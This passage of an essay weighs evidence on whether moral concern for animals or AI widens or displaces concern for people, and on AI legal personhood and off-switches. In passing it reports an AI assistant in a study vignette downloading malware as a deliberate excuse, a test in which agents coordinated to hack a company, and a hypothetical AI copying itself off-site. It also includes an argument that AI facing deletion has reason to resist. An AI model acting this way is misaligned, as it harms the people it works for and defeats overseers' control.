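Their first analysis supports Sinclair. They combined arrests for nine kinds of offence into a single scale. An average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, raised a county's expected score from 69.3 to 71.6, or about 3%. None of the other industries had a significant effect.

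A second analysis, which examined offences separately, gave much less clear results. Fitzgerald and colleagues ran a statistical model better suited to rare events, first for 1994–1997 and then for the whole period. The table converts their estimates per worker into estimates for a slaughterhouse with 175 workers.

| Outcome | 1994–1997 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 8% more | 11% fewer |
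| Arrests for violent crimes | 4% more | 10% fewer |
| Arrests for rape | No significant change | 6% more |
| Arrests for other sex offences | No significant change | 4% more |
| Rapes reported to the police | No significant change | 11% fewer |

The abstract mentions the four increases in arrests but none of the decreases. Fitzgerald and colleagues think the decreases may be due to the Census Bureau adding small businesses that slaughter animals for their owners' own use to its statistics in 1998. But most of these businesses employ very few people, and the study counts workers, not businesses. The average number of slaughterhouse workers per county was 63 in 1997 and 65 in 1998, so the change can hardly have turned an 8% increase into an 11% decrease.

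The two analyses also give conflicting results for the same years. The scale that rose in the first analysis includes offences against the family, but arrests for those offences fell significantly in the second. The paper's arithmetic is also inconsistent. According to the paper, 4,000 slaughterhouse workers would raise total arrests by about 2%, but its per-worker estimate, compounded 4,000 times, would multiply them by six. Because the result depends so much on the choice of model, it is weak support for Sinclair.

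The effects of slaughterhouse work are also hard to separate from those of the towns and the workforce. The comparison industries don't match slaughterhouses well. Laundries and sign makers belonged to sectors with as many immigrant workers but were not among the most dangerous industries, while the other three were dangerous but belonged to sectors with fewer immigrants. Towns that grow quickly often hire more police, who then make more arrests, and the study could not adjust for that. Fitzgerald and colleagues also acknowledge that no one knows whether the people arrested worked in the slaughterhouse.

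There is little evidence that immigrants are to blame for crime in these towns, though local politicians have often blamed them. NC State News' *Debunking Fears* (2009) reports on research that found no increase in crime from the growth of Latino populations drawn to small and medium-sized towns by jobs in meat-packing and textiles. Other features of the meat-packing industry, such as its high staff turnover, might still contribute to crime.

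A better study would compare slaughterhouse workers who kill animals with those who pack the meat in the same building. Both groups share a town and an employer, so if only the workers who kill animals became more violent at home after starting the job, the killing would be the likely reason.

Even a finding that slaughterhouse work harms workers would be evidence more about the effects of killing than about the effects of property. Slaughterhouse workers don't own the cattle, just as John Mann did not own Lydia, the enslaved woman he shot. Because the cattle are property, a company can hire people to kill cattle all day. If the job does harm the workers, a legislature could forbid it or shorten their shifts without changing who owns the cattle.

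### Belief in a gap between humans and animals

Nearly everyone grows up in a society that ranks humans above animals. The Canadian psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson think this ranking makes it easier to look down on people. Calling someone a rat is an insult only because people look down on rats. In their view, the wider someone thinks the gap between humans and animals is, the more they can degrade a disliked group by likening it to animals.

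Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, first tested this with a survey. Students who saw humans and animals as more alike attributed more distinctively human qualities to immigrants, including emotions that most people think animals lack. Students who attributed more of these qualities to immigrants also had more favourable attitudes towards them. A person who says that immigrants feel fear but little remorse is treating them as slightly less human, perhaps without noticing.

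*Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization* (Costello, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned editorials. One argued that animals are similar to humans, another that humans are similar to animals, a third that animals are inferior to humans, and a fourth that humans are superior to animals. Only the first made participants see immigrants as more human. Those who read it also felt more empathy for immigrants and were more likely to think of immigrants and Canadians as one group, and both of these predicted less prejudice.

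Comparing animals to humans has a different effect from comparing humans to animals, even though the likeness is mutual. Telling readers that animals feel and choose as humans do raises their view of animals, while telling them that lust and hunger drive humans as they do animals lowers their view of humans. Costello suggests that people reminded of their animal side find it easier to excuse their own worse attitudes.

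Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, repeated the comparison with essays that participants wrote themselves. Canadian students explained how animals are similar to humans, how humans are similar to animals or, as a control, how telephones are similar to computers. They then rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to take a stand for mistreated members of five marginalised groups, such as Muslims and immigrants. The final sample was the 90 students who did not belong to any of these groups.

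The average was 83 for students who had likened animals to humans, 71 for those who had likened humans to animals, and 77 for the control group, who had written about telephones. The gap between 83 and 71 is fairly large (0.66 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment can't show whether likening animals to humans made students more concerned about other people, likening humans to animals made them less concerned, or both. The students also answered only a few minutes after writing their essays, and they reported what they would do, not what they did.

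The effect on people disappeared with children. Costello showed children aged six to ten a video about similarities between humans and animals. The video narrowed the gap they saw between the two, but Hodson and Dhont (2023) report in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations* that in the larger of her two studies it did not affect how the white children saw Black children. Hodson and Dhont suggest that young children may need something stronger and more concrete. That may be right, but the result is also what we would expect if beliefs about animals don't cause racism.

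Psychologists also disagree about whether these studies measure dehumanization. Critics point out that people readily attribute unpleasant human traits, such as jealousy and corruption, to groups they dislike. Denying a group the nicer human traits may therefore just express dislike. *Dehumanization after all* replies that most studies guard against this by using a balanced set of good and bad traits or adjusting for how desirable each trait is.

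Surveys find fairly consistently that people who are biased against animals are also more prejudiced against people. Psychologists call bias based on species "speciesism". Hodson and Dhont cite studies in which people who more readily accepted the exploitation of animals scored higher for racism, sexism and homophobia. They explain this by a liking for hierarchy that all these attitudes share. Someone who thinks the strong should dominate the weak will apply that to both pigs and immigrants, and changing his view of pigs might not change his view of immigrants.

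The framing experiments are therefore the best evidence that beliefs about animals affect the treatment of people, though they are small and short. Both sides of the debate about AI could use their results. If the same pattern holds for machines, telling people that a chatbot thinks much as they do may be harmless or even make them kinder, while telling them that humans are only machines may do the damage that supporters of the dilution argument fear. However, the participants read nothing about who owns animals, so the experiments don't show whether changing legal status would affect beliefs.

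### Whether property status defeats welfare law

The American legal scholar Gary Francione thinks legal status matters more than anything else. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argues that animal welfare laws can't work properly while animals are property. These laws usually forbid "unnecessary" suffering, which seems to require courts to weigh the animal's interests against the owner's. In practice, he says, courts accept the owner's purpose without question and ask only whether the suffering helps to achieve it, so the laws punish only cruelty that makes no money. If people may raise pigs for meat, for example, then whatever farmers normally do to raise them counts as necessary. Many American states also expressly exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws.

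Ruffin had reasoned in much the same way about slaves in *State v. Mann*. Francione's critics reply that legislators can bind owners if they want to. The British political theorist Robert Garner points out that animals are property in both Britain and the United States, but British law protects them better. Parliament banned fur farming in England and Wales in 2000, although the mink belonged to the farmers and the business made money.

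A dispute over dehorning cattle supports the critics. In the 1880s some British and Irish farmers sawed off their cattle's horns close to the skull, which was extremely painful but made the animals easier to keep together and worth more. Courts in Ireland and Scotland refused to call this cruelty. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), two English judges held that it was cruel, because a small profit could not justify so much pain. The cattle were property in all three countries, so their status can't explain why the courts disagreed. Judges must have had room to decide how much pain an owner's profit could justify.

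Francione is still right that the law usually puts owners' interests ahead of animals'. The US federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Bans tend to come where few owners lose money, as with fur, and much more slowly where millions of people would pay more for food. This seems to me to reflect the political power of an industry and its customers as much as the legal category, since a meat company would lobby just as hard if pigs were classed as something other than property.

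### Animals that are not things

In 1988, Austria amended its civil code to state that animals are not things. Other countries followed with similar wording and a few practical rules.

| Country | In force | What the civil code says | A practical rule that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1988 | Animals are not things, but the rules for things apply unless other rules differ | Someone who injures an animal may have to pay more than it is worth for its treatment |
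| Germany | 1990 | The same in substance | A similar rule on treatment; creditors can't normally seize household pets |
| Switzerland | 2003 | The same in substance | When joint owners of a pet separate, a court can give it to whoever will look after it better |
| France | 2015 | Animals are living beings with feelings, but the rules for property apply, subject to laws that protect them | None of note |
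| Spain | 2022 | Animals are living beings with feelings, and the rules for things apply only where they suit an animal's nature | Courts consider a pet's welfare when a couple divorce |

All five clauses undo much of the change they make. Owners can still buy, sell and, within the limits of welfare law, kill their animals, so the animals are still property regardless of their label in the code.

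German court disputes over injured animals illustrate the effect of such a clause. Suppose a neighbour's dog bites a mongrel that would sell for €50, and the vet charges €2,000 to save the mongrel. The judge starts from the clause, under which the rules for things apply unless the law provides otherwise. Under those rules, someone who damages a thing can pay its value instead of the repair bill if repairs would cost far too much. For cars, courts usually set the limit at 130% of the value, so the owner of a €50 car could claim no more than €65 for repairs.

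The reform of 1990 made an exception for animals, under which treatment is not disproportionate merely because it costs much more than the animal is worth. The judge therefore has to decide whether €2,000 is reasonable for this dog, given its age, health, chances of recovery and how attached its owner is to it. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about a dog bitten by another dog, that an owner whose vet's bill is too high can still recover the reasonable part of it, rather than only the price of the dog.

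The clause helps injured pets, because an owner who expects to get his money back is more likely to pay a vet. But the claim belongs to the owner. If he never takes the dog to a vet, the clause gives the dog no right to sue him or the neighbour. It does even less for hens, since hardly any farmer wants to spend €2,000 on treating one.

There is little sign that the clauses changed how people treat animals on farms. After 1990, German hatcheries went on killing tens of millions of male chicks a year, because the males of egg-laying breeds don't lay and put on little meat. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that commercial interest alone did not justify killing them, but it relied on the Animal Welfare Act and let hatcheries continue until they had another method. A ban took effect in 2022, more than thirty years after the civil code stopped classing animals as things. Swiss farmers,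 by contrast, had to give up battery cages for hens by 1992, eleven years before their country's civil code changed.

The clauses may still have made judges and legislators take animals a little more seriously, and countries where people already cared about animals were probably more likely to adopt them. Both possibilities make the clauses' effects hard to measure. But if the legal label had much effect by itself, German chicks would probably have been protected sooner.

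There seems to be no study of whether Austrians or Germans treated each other better after their civil codes declared that animals are not things. One could compare rates of violence before and after each reform with rates in neighbouring countries, but the German comparison would be nearly useless because Germany reunified in the same year that its clause took effect. A symbolic change that most citizens have never heard of is also unlikely to affect how they treat each other. Declaring that AI systems are not things would therefore probably do little to protect people, unless the declaration came with rules that owners notice.

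### Two differences between animals and AI

Nearly everyone believes that animals suffer, but far fewer people believe that AI systems do. If ignoring suffering hardens people, hurting animals should therefore harden them more than insulting a chatbot does. Research on cruelty has not established that hurting animals hardens people, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect from mistreating AI systems.

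Believing that animals suffer keeps most people from being cruel to them. Beating a dog is also a crime, and the few people who do it are already unusual. Insulting a chatbot is legal, private and free of guilt, so far more people may do it, and do it every day. A very small effect on how each of them treats other people could matter more in total than a large effect on a few hundred convicted animal abusers.

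AI systems also talk, which makes carry-over from them more likely than from animals. People often give an assistant orders that they might also give a colleague, whereas a farmer who shouts at a cow is not practising anything he would say to a colleague. The boy in Garg and Sengupta's study learned from an assistant that shouting gets results, which he could not have learned from a hamster.

People also see language as one of the things that separate humans from animals, so treating a group as animals usually means ignoring what its members say. Animals don't talk, so dealing with them gives people no practice at this, and experiments on animals couldn't detect the effects of such practice. Someone who spends all day dismissing fluent requests and apologies from a machine might start to give less weight to the same words from a stranger online, particularly if he can't tell which of them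 is human.

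## Whether concern for machines widens or displaces concern for people

Some people take a machine's words seriously. A woman who does might stop insulting her chatbot, hesitate before deleting it and sign a petition to protect it from cruelty. Caring about something so unlike herself could make her more sympathetic to refugees and farm animals, but it could also leave her with less time, money and sympathy for them.

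Psychologists use the term "moral circle" for the beings that a person or society is morally concerned about. If concern spreads, caring more about one group leads people to care more about others. But if concern is limited, what people give to machines would otherwise have gone to people and animals, and the dilution argument could then be true of people's feelings as well as of the law.

Time and money are limited. Someone who gives $50 to a charity for robots can't give the same $50 to a food bank, although she could eat out less and give the food bank another $50. Sympathy may not be limited in the same way. Parents have less time for their first child when a second arrives, but they don't usually love the first one less.

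### What a survey or an experiment should find

In a survey, people who care more about AI should also care more about foreigners and animals if concern spreads, and less if it is limited. However, some respondents rate everything highly, perhaps because they are generous or want to seem so. Their answers would produce a positive correlation even if they would sacrifice people for machines when forced to choose, so a good survey would ask respondents to choose as well as to rate.

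To test this, researchers could raise concern for AI in a random half of the participants, perhaps by having them read about a machine that might suffer, and then measure how all the participants treat other people. The first half should treat people better than the second half does if concern spreads, and worse if concern is limited. Asking participants to divide a fixed sum between machines and people would be a poor measure, because any money given to one must be taken from the other. If participants could also keep some of the money, they could give more to machines by keeping less, without giving less to people.

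### Contact with one group and attitudes to another

The best evidence that concern spreads comes from research on prejudice between groups of people. Friendly contact with members of another group tends to improve people's attitudes to that group. The psychologist Thomas Pettigrew found in European surveys that people with such contact also had better attitudes to groups they had not met. He called this the secondary transfer effect.

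Nicole Tausch and colleagues surveyed people in Cyprus, Northern Ireland and Texas for a 2010 study. People who had more contact with one outgroup (a group they did not belong to) tended to have better attitudes to a second one. This held after the researchers adjusted for contact with the second group and for people's wish to give socially acceptable answers.

A correlation like this can't show which came first. Making a Catholic friend may lead a Protestant in Belfast to think better of immigrants, or she may have made the friend because she was already open to people unlike herself. Tausch and colleagues also followed 411 people in Northern Ireland over time, and found that contact predicted later attitudes even after they accounted for earlier ones. That is better evidence, because later attitudes can't cause earlier contact. But the researchers did not assign friends at random, so an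 unmeasured factor could still have influenced both contact and attitudes.

The effect tends to be stronger when people see the second group as similar to the first. Few people see chatbots and refugees as similar, so transfer between them may be weak. In a study of a much closer pair, included in Manoli and Pauketat's review, children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than children who did not. This is a correlation, and other differences between families with and without dogs may explain it. The study also concerns spread towards machines rather than from them.

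The review also describes research in which people gave more to human charities after a robot hugged them. Here, contact with a machine did change how people treated other people, but the robot gave the hug, so the research is weak evidence about what happens when a person is kind to a robot.

### Who cares about AI

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) surveyed 300 Americans and analysed the answers of 283. It measured concern for AI in several ways, including support for a ban on cruel treatment, willingness to campaign for AI rights, and whether people thought fairness applied to artificial beings.

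The strongest predictors of concern for AI had little to do with attitudes to other people. Science-fiction fans cared more about AI, as did people who had positive feelings towards it or who saw the boundary between technology and living things as vague. People cared less if they showed what Pauketat and Anthis call "substratism", a prejudice against beings not made of biological material.

The survey measured liking for hierarchy, which tends to go with both racism and bias against animals, but it did not directly measure prejudice against immigrants or minorities. If concern for AI were part of a general sympathy for the powerless, people who disliked hierarchy should have shown more of it. But liking for hierarchy hardly predicted concern for AI, and its correlation with substratism was only 0.16. These links may be weak partly because few people in the sample liked hierarchy much.

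Attitudes to animals were not much better predictors. People who avoided some or all animal products were not significantly more likely than others to think that fairness applies to AI. They did donate more when Pauketat and Anthis offered everyone a $2 bonus to keep or give away, but most of the donations went to two animal and wildlife charities. The list included no charity for people in need, so the donations can't show whether concern for non-humans takes money from people.

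Participants also placed 12 beings and things inside or outside their moral circle. People with wider circles were somewhat more likely to support policies that protect AI, with a correlation of 0.30. This overstates the link between concern for AI and concern for everyone else, because the 12 included a robot and an AI.

A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, put ratings for refugees, people of another religion, chimpanzees, chickens and even murderers in one group. Ratings for robots and AI instead grouped partly with support for AI rights and partly with ratings for apple trees. In this sample, concern for unfamiliar people was related to concern for animals, as it should be if concern spreads, but concern for machines was largely separate from both.

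People who cared about robots did not care noticeably less about refugees, which is evidence against strong displacement. The evidence is weak, though, because participants could put all 12 in the innermost circle without having to choose between them.

### From one AI to all AIs

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports experiments on moral spillover, but from one AI to other AIs. Participants read about a human or AI assistant with a deadline at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did the job.

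In the first experiment, with 727 participants, people who read about a chatbot that behaved badly thought chatbot assistants in general were more likely to behave immorally and deserved less moral concern. People who read about a human assistant who behaved badly thought much the same of human personal assistants.

In the second experiment, the assistant was called Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs and humans in general. On a seven-point scale, people rated the moral concern AIs deserve at 3.65 after reading about a bad AI, compared with 4.28 after the neutral story. They rated the moral concern humans deserve at 6.34 after reading about a bad human, compared with 6.59. Manoli and colleagues report that only the first drop was statistically significant, but their standard errors (about 0.05 for each average) suggest that a direct comparison of the two human conditions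 would have detected the second, smaller drop. Reading about one bad human may therefore also slightly lower the moral concern people think humans in general deserve.

Participants in the second experiment rated both groups regardless of which story they read. Manoli and colleagues used the extra ratings to check that a story about wrongdoing had not simply made people more negative about everyone. They did not set out to test whether a machine's misconduct changes how people regard humans.

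One suggested reason people judge all AIs by one is that they see AIs as much alike but know how varied humans are. If moral judgments spread within a category, concern for a chatbot should spread easily to other chatbots and much less easily to people. It would reach people only if the chatbot's users saw it as the same kind of thing as a person.

### People who value nature above other people

Some campaigners have been concerned for both animals and people. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, also helped found the first national society against cruelty to animals in 1824. But a government can protect animals while persecuting people. Nazi Germany passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, the year it began to drive Jews out of public life.

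Joshua Rottman, Charlie Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos looked for a milder version of this split in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (2021). In three studies with 985 participants, they compared the moral worth people gave to animals and ecosystems with the moral worth they gave to marginalised or stigmatised humans. More than a third of participants valued nature above these humans.

This does not contradict the surveys in which people who look down on animals also tend to look down on minorities. Someone can care more than average about both and still put forests ahead of prisoners. It does show that people with a wide moral circle can still give some humans low priority.

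Rottman and colleagues also found that "tree-huggers" showed no more total moral concern than "human-lovers". They took this as a sign that concern is limited, so that people who give more to nature have less for outgroups. However, equal totals would be likely even without a limit. Let *N* be someone's concern for nature and *O* their concern for outgroups. Whether a person counts as a tree-hugger depends on the difference, *N* − *O*, while the total is *N* + *O*. The covariance of the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the variance of *N* minus the variance of *O*. If concern for nature varies between people about as much as concern for outgroups, this covariance is close to zero, and the two groups would have similar totals whether or not concern is limited.

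Other researchers have used tasks that limit how much concern people can give. In a 2019 paper on political differences in moral concern, Adam Waytz and colleagues asked Americans to divide 100 units of concern among circles ranging from close family to everything that exists. Liberals gave a larger share to non-humans than conservatives did. This shows people's priorities when they have to choose, but they had to choose only because the task fixed the total.

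Rottman and colleagues' finding about how people attribute mental capacity is more relevant to AI. Tree-huggers attributed relatively more mental capacity to animals and relatively less to human outgroups, while human-lovers did the reverse. Someone might similarly credit a charming chatbot with rich feelings and a homeless stranger with few. The finding is also a correlation, so it does not establish that attributing more mental capacity to one group made people attribute less to the other.

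### AI that seems to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested this by experiment. They showed 195 people a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dancing to music and half saw it doing parkour, running and jumping over obstacles. Everyone read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue robot. Kim and McGill expected dancing to suggest emotion, and participants did attribute more of a mind to the dancing robot (3.29 versus 2.81 on a seven-point scale).

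Participants then rated their support for replacing factory workers' meals with nutritional shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that monitored and timed every movement. Both groups mostly disliked the ideas, with average support of 3.04 out of 7 among those who had watched the dance and 2.64 among those who had watched the parkour. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the effect of a supposed AI partner on people's ratings of a stranger's caption.

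The table gives the main results of all five of Kim and McGill's studies. "Dehumanization" is how strongly participants agreed, on a seven-point scale, that people are, for example, superficial, cold or lacking in self-restraint.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Outcome | AI seemed more emotional | AI seemed less emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Robot dancing or doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
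| 2, ordinary robot | 451 in both parts | The same videos | Dehumanization | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| 2, robot with superhuman vision | 451 in both parts | The same videos | Dehumanization | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 651, including a third group | Therapy program or survey program | Dehumanization | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 280 | Article on AI's emotional abilities or its limits | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
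| 5 | 331 | Customer service assistant that adapts to emotions or writes summaries | Gave a bonus to a mental health fund for staff | 37% | 50% |

The third group in Study 3 read about a program that made medical diagnoses. They thought it was better at planning and reasoning than the survey program, but no better at feeling. Their dehumanization score was 2.92, not significantly different from the survey group's. Apparently the appearance of feeling, rather than intelligence, lowered people's view of humans.

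Kim and McGill explain the effect by comparing it with how people judge politicians. After thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because they treat him as typical. Likewise, if an AI seems emotional enough to count as roughly a person, it affects people's idea of what a person is. Since nearly everyone thinks an AI has less of a mind than a human, including it lowers how much of a mind they think humans have on average.

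### The condition that reverses the effect

Study 2 tested that explanation. Some participants read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. No human can do this, so Kim and McGill expected it to remind people that the robot was a different kind of thing. The result reversed among these participants, and those who had watched the dance dehumanized others less than those who had watched the parkour.

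The reversal is hard to explain if concern is a fixed quantity, so that any concern a machine gains is taken from humans. A separate test with 308 people found that superhuman vision did not significantly change how much mind they saw in the robot. On that view, the dancing robot should therefore have reduced concern for humans equally in either case.

The figures from Study 4 don't fit a fixed sum either, because the typical person's rating fell by much less than AI's rose. Participants rated both on a scale from 0, a mere object, to 100, a fully mature human. Reading that AI understands emotions, rather than that it has trouble with them, raised AI's rating by about 14 points and lowered the typical person's by about 6. Study 5 found a similar pattern, with the AI gaining about 10 points and a human operator losing about 5.

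### How far to trust these results

Kim and McGill registered all five studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked favourable results afterwards. But several of the effects are small and only just statistically significant, so it would be valuable for other researchers to repeat the studies.

The gift card result is the hardest to interpret. The article on AI's limits told participants that machines lack the empathy and intuition natural to humans. This may have raised their view of people, so the emotional AI may not have lowered it. The other article praised AI, which could have made a gift card from Amazon, a technology company, more attractive than one from Costco.

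Study 5 avoids the first problem, because the description of the less emotional assistant did not praise humans. But participants who read that the software would meet customers' emotional needs may have thought the staff would have an easier job and need less help. Kim and McGill found that people who saw the operator as less human were less likely to donate. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that participants thought the staff needed less help, because Kim and McGill did not randomly assign how human the operator seemed.

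Still, these experiments provide the evidence that Bryson's claim that humanising robots dehumanises people had lacked. They suggest that the effect is real, at least for a few minutes, and that it depends on how similar the machine seems to a person. They can't fully explain the results of the economic games, where people cooperated less after playing with bots that showed no emotion.

### Robots as outsiders

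Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They argued that when people notice robots, racial and religious differences between humans seem small. For example, a Christian and a Muslim who both work beside a machine may notice how much they have in common.

Jackson and colleagues reported six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human outgroups. In later experiments, participants reminded of the growing robot workforce expressed less prejudice and were more willing to accept outgroup members as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, they also paid ingroup and outgroup members more equally. The researchers attribute these effects to "panhumanism", a sense that all humans belong to one group.

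This is a kind of moral spillover, but it doesn't require anyone to care about robots, and it may even depend on people seeing robots as outsiders. Persuading the public to think of machines as members of the community might therefore weaken the effect.

### How both findings could be true

Much of the disagreement could come from whether people see AI as similar to humans or different from them. Kim and McGill's ordinary dancing robot seemed similar enough to people to lower people's standing. The robots in Jackson and colleagues' studies were a separate workforce, so their effect may have been closer to that of the robot with X-ray vision, which made people seem more human.

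The two sets of studies also measured different things. Kim and McGill mostly asked about people in general or about workers, whereas Jackson and colleagues compared how participants treated their own group and others. Suppose someone rates the humanity of her own group at 90 out of 100 and that of immigrants at 80. After meeting an emotional chatbot, she rates them at 84 and 78. She now rates both groups lower, which would count as harm in a study of dehumanization. But the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 6, which would count as progress in a study of prejudice.

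The same distinction may explain why comparing animals to humans and comparing AI to humans had opposite effects. In Costello and Hodson's research, reading that animals resemble humans made people see immigrants as more human, whereas Kim and McGill's participants saw people as less human after reading that AI resembles humans in its emotions. Immigrants start with a lower rating than people in general, so their rating has more room to rise if readers become less strict about who counts as fully human. Alternatively, machines and animals may affect people differently.

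Competition for jobs could reverse the effect that Jackson and colleagues found. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported in 2020 that people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants, in American and European data going back to 1986. In an experiment on layoffs, they found that automation may also lead people to discriminate more against immigrants. A worker who sees a robot as a common rival may feel closer to his immigrant colleagues, but he may become hostile to them if he thinks few jobs are left.

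One experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would show everyone the same AI, describe it to some participants as much like a person and to others as very different, and tell half of each group that it threatened their jobs. Participants would then rate their own group and outsiders separately, so that researchers would not mistake lower regard for everyone for less prejudice. Researchers would also need to ask how much participants cared about the AI, because someone can believe that a chatbot has feelings and still not mind hurting it.

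## Legal personhood for machines and the strength of human rights

Kim and McGill's participants thought slightly less of people after watching a robot that seemed emotional, but nobody lost a right as a result. People gain and lose rights through courts and legislatures, so the legal side of the dilution argument needs legal evidence. Its proponents claim that rights conflict, so many new holders would outweigh the old ones. They also claim that companies would use a machine's personhood to escape liability or gain powers, and that the word "person" would lose its force if it covered chatbots. Americans have had similar arguments about companies, which have been persons under the US constitution since the 1880s.

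### Outnumbering the existing holders

Suppose AI systems could vote in a town with 10,000 human voters. A company that wanted a different mayor could start 10,001 copies of its model within hours and outvote them all. Hoel calls the result an absurd level of human disempowerment.

In *Microsoft AI CEO*, an opinion article in Mint, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill as predicting that a few years after the first AI systems that matter morally, "their collective interests would outweigh those of all humans on Earth combined". Suleyman thinks this should be unacceptable to anyone concerned about humanity's future. But these interests would still exist if the law refused to recognise them, so MacAskill's prediction is a better reason for not building such systems than for denying them rights once they exist.

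New voters have outnumbered existing ones before, as in South Carolina, where Black men became a majority of registered voters after Congress made the southern states let them vote in 1867. Many white people there complained of being outvoted, but that was no argument against the reform, since the new voters had as much right to vote as they did. With AI, though, a company could create voters and choose their opinions, which would corrupt an election even if every copy deserved a vote.

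Legal personhood has never been enough to get a vote, however. Children and companies are both legal persons. In 1875 the US Supreme Court held that Virginia Minor was a citizen but that states could still reserve the vote for men. A legislature could therefore let an AI system hold a bank account without granting it any further rights. The Future of Life Institute warns that some campaigners want more than this. UFAIR, an organisation that argues for AI rights, seeks more than the limited personhood of a company.

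### Whether an AI with rights could have an off-switch

Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, worries more about control than about elections. He argues that AI rights would rupture "our existing political and ethical frameworks", and that people might be unable to control a very capable system that believed it had rights. He blames Anthropic for encouraging this belief, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He says Claude's statements of the same uncertainty repeat its training and are not evidence that it matters morally.

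He also cites a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were violating their rights. But those agents had no legal rights, so the attack shows that withholding rights doesn't keep AI under control. Researchers could separately test whether believing they had rights would have made the agents more dangerous, by training similar models with and without that belief.

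Microsoft has turned Suleyman's view into draft rules for its models. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the draft, published in September 2026, forbids the models to claim consciousness, feelings or legal personhood. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that the models must not resist correction or shutdown, and must fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and promised a revised version by the end of the year to guide its model development from 2027.

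The code would partly address Hoel's fear that AI systems will campaign for their own rights, at least for systems made by Microsoft, but it would not stop people from campaigning on their behalf. If a model did have feelings, a rule against mentioning them would also hide some of the evidence that Suleyman says he wants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he wrote in November that he would change his mind if such evidence emerged, and that anyone who has it must publish it immediately. If consciousness began to appear in training, he would call for all AI development to stop until engineers could remove it. That is close to Bryson's position, and it leaves open what a court should do if somebody builds a conscious machine anyway.

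Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, start from that case. They distinguish a kill switch, which deletes a system permanently, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state. They argue that US law would allow a compulsory off-switch in almost every situation that matters for safety, even if the system were a natural person with a right to go on existing. They don't think today's chatbots qualify as natural persons, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

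Human rights already have limits of this kind. A state can confine someone with a dangerous infection, but it must justify the confinement and let the person challenge it. American courts decide how much procedural protection someone should get by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what the government needs to protect.

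If an AI with rights managed a hospital's drug orders and started copying itself to outside computers, the hospital could suspend it immediately and hold a hearing afterwards. Waiting could be disastrous, and a pause would take nothing from the AI that the hospital couldn't restore. The hospital would need a much better reason to delete it.

This is a good answer to the claim that rights and an off-switch can't coexist, but it understates the drawbacks. A system that is switched off and never restarted is effectively deleted, so the right would mean little without regular reviews, which would take up judges' time that people also need. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI could do the reviewing, but then safety would depend on people having built one. A company could also sue in its machine's name to stop a regulator from switching the machine off, which would turn the machine's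 right into a power for the company.

Alexander and Simon think refusing rights could be dangerous too. A system that expects deletion has a reason to resist, and they say security staff would rather deal with one that cooperates than face the danger of one that doesn't. They support this with game theory, which shows that cooperation could be rational for a machine but not that real machines would reason that way.

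They also warn that societies have suffered conflict and breakdown when the law gave beings a lower status than they and many others thought they deserved. In the United States, for example, the Dred Scott ruling against Black citizenship was supposed to settle the dispute over slavery but inflamed it, and the Civil War began four years later. Refusing rights to a machine that feels nothing wrongs nobody, but people might still fight about it if millions believed that the machine felt something.

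### Companies that blame the machine

A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son talked to its chatbot for months and then killed himself. As Schneier recounts, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product-liability law did not apply because the company provided a service rather than a product. If both arguments had succeeded, the chatbot's words would have had the protection of human speech, and the family could not have sued over them as a faulty product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument and allowed the case to continue, without deciding who was responsible for the boy's death.

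Schneier lists other companies that have tried something similar. OpenAI claimed free speech in its answer to the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself. In the same document, it said that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got round its safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI told a Colorado court that everything its chatbot Grok writes is protected speech, but when Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model.

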